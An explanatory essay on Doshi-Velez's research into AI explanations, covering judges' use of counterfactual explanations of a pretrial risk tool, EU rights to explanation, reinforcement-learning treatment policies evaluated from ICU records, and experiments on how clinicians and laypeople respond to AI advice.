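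Requiring explanations creates engineering work that small companies may struggle to afford, and it can lead designers to choose a less accurate model that is easier to defend. Doshi-Velez and colleagues would not require an explanation of why a toaster signals that the bread is ready. For loans, they think society may accept slightly lower accuracy to be able to check for discrimination.

Doshi-Velez and her co-authors recommended that, for the time being, an AI system should have to explain a decision whenever the law would require a person to. A lower standard would let companies use software to avoid accountability, while a higher one could hold back useful systems, at a cost nobody had measured. The researchers expected the standard to change as evidence on costs came in.

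Holding AI systems to the same standard of explanation as people is sensible as a minimum, but the comparison Doshi-Velez and her colleagues make between the two gives a reason to ask for more. People can explain a decision long afterwards without having planned to, but their accounts are often inaccurate. An AI system can explain past decisions only if its designers arranged to store the data. Once they have, anyone with access can reproduce a decision exactly and rerun it as often as needed, changing one entry each time, which is impossible with a loan officer. If a bank already keeps these records, holding its model only to the loan officer's standard leaves the best available test unused.

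### Judges and hypothetical defendants

The legal argument assumes that people will understand counterfactuals. In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022), Yacoby, Green and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, tried counterfactuals out on eight sitting judges in two US states. All eight worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses nine facts about a defendant, such as age and earlier failures to appear in court, to give separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing a hearing and the risk of being arrested again. A local table then turns the scores into a recommendation, from simple release to much stricter conditions.

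Each judge thought aloud while working through a few realistic but made-up cases. In each case, the judge decided whether to release the defendant, then saw a list of changes to the defendant's record, any one of which would have altered the recommendation. The judge could then revise the decision.

At first the judges mistook the changes for facts. One judge read that a defendant had one failure to appear instead of two and asked if that was what he was looking at now. Lists with changes in both directions confused others, because the changes could not all be true of one defendant. When the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges stopped considering them. For the last four judges, the team added an interactive lesson on what counterfactuals mean and how to use them. These judges could explain the idea back, but they also ignored the counterfactuals.

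Yacoby and colleagues suspect that legal training is the cause. Lawyers often ask whether an injury would have happened if the defendant had acted more carefully, which is a question about a person's conduct rather than the behaviour of a tool. A simpler explanation may be that judges who don't rely on the tool have little reason to study how sensitive it is. Several said they gave it little weight, and one never looked at its recommendations in court, though people tend to underestimate how much such advice affects them. One judge did see a use for the counterfactuals, and would want to know what was going on with the tool if a single change moved its recommendation several steps.

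The study had only eight judges and tested one way of displaying the changes, so it does not show that counterfactuals are useless in court. It also tested them as advice to the decision-maker, while the 2017 paper was mostly concerned with people who challenge a decision afterwards. A defence lawyer might make good use of the fact that one old conviction had changed the recommendation. Still, the judges misread counterfactuals that accurately described the tool. Even an accurate explanation can therefore do harm. As Yacoby and colleagues note, a judge who detained someone over a hypothetical conviction would probably violate that person's right to due process.

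The judges may also have wanted a different kind of help. A risk score predicts what a defendant will do, but it cannot determine how much risk justifies jailing someone awaiting trial. Doshi-Velez and Kortz discussed such decisions in an April 2025 talk at Harvard, *Denoising and Discretion*. Their examples included whether a workplace accident was due to negligence and whether to deport a particular person. People want someone to use discretion in these cases and consider the whole situation, but not decide on a whim. According to the talk's announcement, designers have built the wrong kind of support because they assumed AI was helping with a prediction when often it isn't.

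With the Public Safety Assessment, for example, courts, prosecutors and public defenders choose which recommendation each pair of scores should lead to, based on local policy and resources. A counterfactual about the final recommendation therefore mixes a prediction with a policy, and a judge who disagrees with only one of them can't tell whether the prediction or the policy led to it.

### Rights to explanation in the European Union

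EU law now gives a refused loan applicant a stronger claim to an explanation than it did in 2017. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disputed whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it does (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). In that case, a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit as insufficient.

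The Court held that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to the 2017 paper's second question. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must show it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The words "actually applied" rule out an invented account, but a lender could still choose the most flattering example from the many changes in data that would have led to a different result.

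Article 86 of the AI Act adds a second right. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, it applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

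Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The July amendment postponed many of the Act's other rules on high-risk systems, but Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended timetable, does not list Article 86 among the exceptions to the general date. However, lawmakers also postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, until 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list. The timetable therefore leaves it unclear whether Article 86 covers credit scoring before then. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until that date, while an applicant could answer that lawmakers left the date of Article 86 alone when they changed the others.

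## Reliable models and better decisions in medicine

Whether the judges lost anything by ignoring counterfactuals about their risk tool depends on how good the tool's advice was. Doshi-Velez's medical research treats the soundness of advice and its effect on the person who receives it as separate problems. Researchers can't judge whether advice is sound without knowing what would happen to patients if doctors followed it. They also have to watch clinicians use the advice to see whether it helps, because clinicians can ignore good advice and follow bad advice.

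### Learning a treatment policy from old records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors in intensive care decide every few hours how much fluid to give a patient with sepsis, and how much vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, a team that included Doshi-Velez, describe how a program can learn such decisions from the records of 19,275 patients. The researchers have to define three things:

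- The state is a summary of the patient's condition, drawn here from 47 features such as vital signs and laboratory results.
- The actions are the possible treatments. Five levels of fluid and five of vasopressor give 25 combinations.
- The reward is a number the program tries to make large. It is positive if the patient survives, negative if the patient dies, and zero until then.

A policy is a rule that assigns a treatment to each state. The program then searches for a policy with the highest expected reward. This method is called reinforcement learning.

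The policies that Gottesman and colleagues obtained tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors treat nearly all such patients aggressively, and many die anyway, which made aggressive treatment look useless. The records contained almost no untreated patients for comparison, so the program rated minimal treatment, which doctors rarely try, above treatments with known poor results. The asthma rule came from a similar gap in the data, where aggressive treatment had made a dangerous condition look safe.

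The policies were also unstable. The team summarised each patient's condition by sorting it into one of 100 groups. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 groups, that figure fell to 14%.

### Judging a policy that no doctor has followed

A hospital can't ethically try such a policy on patients just to see whether it works. Off-policy evaluation estimates how patients would fare under a new policy from the records of patients whose doctors followed a different one. A common method, importance sampling, gives each past patient a weight. For each decision, it divides the probability that the new policy would choose the treatment the patient received by the probability that doctors would choose it, then multiplies these ratios together. If the new policy recommends exactly one treatment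 at each decision, a patient who received a different treatment even once gets a weight of zero.

In an example with invented numbers, a hospital has records of 10,000 patients with ten decisions each. Each of the doctors' decisions has the same chance of matching the new policy, independently of the rest.

| Agreement at each decision | Patients who match on all ten |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3,487 |
| 80% | 1,074 |
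| 70% | 282 |
| 50% | 10 |

The estimate in the last row depends on ten people, so one more death among them would lower the estimated survival rate by ten percentage points. The policies that differ most from current practice, and so might improve it most, have the fewest matches.

The sepsis patients' treatment involved 13 decisions on average. Gottesman and colleagues compared the learned policy with the doctors' own, with random treatment and with no treatment. One estimator, which uses a model of patients to reduce noise, rated the learned policy above the doctors' policy. An estimator without such a model showed no advantage. Even the first estimator gave all four policies fairly similar median scores, and a method that barely distinguishes random treatment from medical care can't validate a new policy.

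The errors can also favour bad policies. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) gives the example of a policy that never treats critically ill patients. Doctors almost always treat people who are dying, so the records of most patients who died would get weights near zero, and the policy would score misleadingly well.

Researchers can avoid the matching problem by testing policies on simulated patients. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds one of its test environments from 3,910 synthetic intensive-care stays, which a program generated by imitating real records. But if the real records lack something that influenced the doctors, the synthetic ones will lack it too.

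No statistical test can show that patient records include everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome. Gottesman and colleagues therefore describe interpretability as a fallback for when quantitative checks are not enough, and recommend asking clinicians whether the summary of a patient leaves out anything important.

### Showing experts the records behind an estimate

Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, gave clinicians a more specific job. Their method explains the estimate of a policy's value, rather than the policy. It takes one step in one patient's record (the patient's condition, the treatment and what happened next) and calculates how much the estimate would change without it:

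influence = |estimate without the step − estimate with it| ÷ |estimate with it|

The team worked out formulas that give this number without redoing the whole evaluation for every step. They flagged any step with an influence above 5%, which leads to one of three results:

- If the program flags nothing, the estimate doesn't depend heavily on any single step.
- If it flags some steps, an expert judges whether they are typical of real patients.
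- If a flagged step leads to a situation where no similar patient received the treatment the policy recommends, the records can't support an evaluation.

The researchers tested this on simulated cancer patients, for whom they knew the right answer. The estimate was off by less than 1% when the program flagged nothing and by 38% when it found such a dead end.

They then used real records of patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The policy under evaluation recommended whatever doctors most often did for similar patients. The program flagged six of the 6,863 steps. One of them, with an influence of 29%, showed a steep drop in blood pressure that nobody had treated. An intensive-care doctor saw that the patient was alert, with normal urine output and stable pressure before and after, and concluded that the reading was either an error or a brief, unimportant dip. In another flagged step,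 treatment seemed to come late, which the doctor attributed to a wrong time stamp. After the team corrected these records, neither step was influential.

This is a good use of an expert's time, since six cases are few enough to study closely and the doctor knew things that the data did not include. But the method looks for fragile estimates, and a biased estimate can be very stable. If thousands of asthma patients had received extra care, removing any one of them would barely change the estimate, so the program would flag none of them. Gottesman and colleagues acknowledge that an evaluation can fail in ways their method doesn't detect.

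### Advising only where doctors disagree

Doshi-Velez's group also made the problem smaller by searching an intensive-care database for patients in very similar conditions whose doctors had treated them differently. She told The Harvard Crimson in 2024 that they found "on the order of 15 types of situations". The number varies with the version of the method. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) reports 33 groups of such cases, and *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 19.

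Zhang and colleagues considered four options for patients with low blood pressure: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both. Their method has four steps:

1. A program learns which measurements make two patients similar, by predicting what doctors did.
2. It marks a moment as a decision point if at least two of the treatments were each given to 20 or more similar patients.
3. It groups these moments into decision regions.
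4. It estimates which treatment leads to the best results in each region. Everywhere else, it leaves current practice alone.

This reduced 102,844 moments to the 19 regions, few enough for the recommendations to fit in one chart. It also eased the matching problem, because the policy makes fewer decisions and recommends only treatments that doctors often choose. The effective sample size, a rough measure of how many patients contribute to an estimate, was 705 to 785 for the new policies, against 1,000 for current practice. In earlier attempts with the same database, it was a few hundred at most.

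Clinicians could then question individual recommendations. In one region, the policy favoured both fluids and vasopressors for patients who had already received a lot of each and needed extra oxygen. Doctors may have limited treatment in these cases to keep fluid out of the lungs. In the two regions with the most severe cases, two of the three versions of the policy recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients may have been beyond help. The recommendation could also be the same error that Gottesman and colleagues found in 2018, but doctors can see it in a chart of 19 regions.

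Disagreement between doctors is ambiguous. Two doctors may treat similar patients differently out of habit, in which case comparing the results is informative, or because one of them noticed something that nobody recorded. Zhang and colleagues read the notes of 50 patients whose doctors had departed from the policy's advice. The notes contained plans, such as reducing a drug, but no reasons for specific choices. The method also cannot help where all the doctors make the same mistake.

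Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, developed an algorithm with a mathematical guarantee. It recommends a treatment only if the records contain at least N examples of it in similar patients and those patients did at least as well as similar patients overall. Otherwise it defers to the doctor. On intensive-care data with N set to 50, it deferred more than 95% of the time.

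For problems with a finite list of states, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than current practice by no more than

V ÷ (1 − γ) × √(ln(C ÷ δ) ÷ N)

Here V is the highest possible value of a policy, γ (between 0 and 1) sets how much later rewards count, and C is the number of state-treatment pairs with at least N examples. Earlier guarantees weakened as the total number of possible pairs grew, including pairs that doctors never tried, so this one is often much tighter. It can still be too loose to reassure a hospital. With N = 50, C = 100, γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the formula allows a loss of 3.9 times V, although no policy can lose more than V. To limit the loss to a tenth of V, the hospital would need about 76,000 examples of each recommended treatment in each state. In practice, the method's safety depends mostly on how seldom it gives advice and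 how easily a doctor can check that advice.

### What 220 clinicians did with advice

Even perfect advice helps patients only if clinicians use it well. Jacobs, Pradier, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* with 220 US clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, most of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose a drug for each of 17 invented patients, five without advice and 12 with it. Five experienced specialists had rated 24 drugs for each patient as poor (0), fair (0.5) or best (1), and the clinician's score was the specialists' most common rating of the chosen drug.

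The advice came from a simulated system so the researchers could control its errors. It recommended a best choice in two cases out of three and a poor choice in the third. Some recommendations had no explanation. Others had a placebo (a statement that the advice was based on the patient's diagnostic codes), a feature-based explanation listing four items from the patient's history, or a set of relevant prescribing rules, such as preferring sedating drugs for people with insomnia.

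| Advice | Explanation | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.357 |
| Correct | All types together | 0.384 |
| Wrong | All types together | 0.299 |
| Wrong | No explanation | 0.298 |
| Wrong | Placebo | 0.311 |
| Wrong | Feature-based | 0.262 |
| Wrong | Prescribing rules | 0.327 |

Clinicians scored 0.356 across all the cases with advice, about the same as without it. The simulated system alone would have scored 0.667. Wrong advice significantly lowered accuracy, which is evidence of overreliance. The small gain from correct advice could have been due to chance.

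Jacobs and colleagues showed that clinicians did worse with wrong advice and a feature-based explanation (0.262) than with no advice. They did not show that the explanation made wrong advice more harmful, because the difference from wrong advice without an explanation (0.298) was not significant. The safer conclusion is that none of the explanations reliably protected clinicians from bad advice.

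Clinicians lost more accuracy by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice, although Jacobs and colleagues emphasise overreliance. They would have scored 1 on the cases with correct recommendations if they had accepted them all, but they scored 0.384. Those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning followed the advice only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity, and greater familiarity was associated with lower accuracy. A hospital that surveyed its doctors about such a tool would learn little about whether it worked. The clinicians in the study rated wrong recommendations only slightly less useful than correct ones (3.40 against 3.52 on a five-point scale), and their confidence in their own choices hardly changed between no advice, correct advice and wrong advice. The type of explanation also made no significant difference to how useful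 they found the system.

The experiment tested real experts outside their real work, so it falls somewhat short of application-grounded evaluation. The researchers reused only five patient descriptions with new names and ages, and clinicians couldn't ask the patients anything. The researchers also attributed each recommendation to a different model, so clinicians couldn't learn over time how far to trust one system, which may explain some of their neglect of good advice. The clinicians received fixed recommendations in 2019, so the results may not apply to doctors who can question a language model about its reasoning.

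### Advice that makes people think

Doshi-Velez concludes that designers should change what the system offers. In the interview with The Harvard Crimson, she proposed presenting three or five options with the expected pros and cons of each, which makes the user think about them. A user who is simply told what to do may comply because the AI seems authoritative, or because ignoring it would be hard to justify to an employer if something went wrong.

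A list of options alone is probably not enough. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians already saw five options, with scores for how likely the patient was to continue or drop out of treatment. When the advice was wrong, the other four options were all reasonable. But the screen highlighted one drug, and the scores didn't show what a particular patient would gain or lose with each option. Nobody has shown that adding these pros and cons would have helped.

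Her group also built a prototype that lets users change the model's inputs. It fills in a patient's conditions from the health record, and the doctor or patient can switch each one on or off. For example, someone who sleeps badly but has no diagnosis of insomnia can switch insomnia on to avoid drugs that disturb sleep. Users can therefore add information that the record lacks, which an explanation of the model's reasoning would not let them do.

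Evaluating an AI's advice takes time, and US primary care appointments last about 20 minutes on average. For *Designing AI for Trust and Collaboration in Time-Constrained Medical Decisions*, Jacobs, He and colleagues showed prototypes to primary care clinicians, who did not want to decide whether to trust the system every time they used it. The researchers recommend explanations that appear on request and compare the AI's advice with the usual standard of care.

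A contrastive explanation says why one option is better than another. Unlike a counterfactual explanation, it doesn't change the input. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, including Doshi-Velez, built a system that predicts the user's likely mistake and addresses it (*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, 2024). One model recommends an option, and another, trained on choices people made without help, predicts what most people would pick. The system finds where the two options differ, and a language model puts the differences into words.

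In the test, 628 laypeople chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training for her. According to the explanation, resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility. Participants did five tasks alone, 14 with their assigned form of help, and then five more alone. The simulated AI was right in 71.4% of the tasks where it gave advice.

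| Help during the 14 tasks | Accuracy afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| No AI | 0.32 |
| AI with an ordinary explanation | 0.39 |
| AI contrasted with a random alternative | 0.41 |
| AI contrasted with the user's own earlier choice | 0.43 |
| AI contrasted with the predicted choice | 0.47 |

These scores are adjusted for how well people did at the start. People learned significantly more from contrasts with the predicted choice than from ordinary explanations. The advantage over a random alternative was only marginally significant, so it is less certain that predicting the mistake matters. The comparison with no AI may overstate the benefit of AI help, because the researchers excluded people who scored below 20% with AI help and report no such rule for those who worked alone. They also tested people immediately afterwards, so the study doesn't show how long the learning lasts.

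Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time, whether they saw ordinary explanations or contrasts with the predicted choice. Accuracy while using the AI was also similar (0.58 and 0.56). Buçinca and colleagues point out that whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative shown was even worse, so people were comparing two poor choices. A clinical system that can't detect its own errors could easily present doctors with the same kind of comparison. For now, contrastive explanations look more useful for training people than for protecting them from errors, although a better-trained doctor may eventually catch more of them.

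In the abstract of *Effective AI Decision Support*, a talk at Boston University, Doshi-Velez says the case for interpretability in decision support assumes that designers can show people the model, or the parts of it that matter most, and that people will use what they see to make better choices. She believes models can help people decide better, but only if designers think carefully about both assumptions, and she is working on them with intensive-care doctors and humanitarian crisis negotiators. A chart of 19 decision regions largely meets the first assumption. Zhang and colleagues did not test the second, which would take an experiment measuring whether doctors who had studied the chart chose better treatments than doctors who had not.
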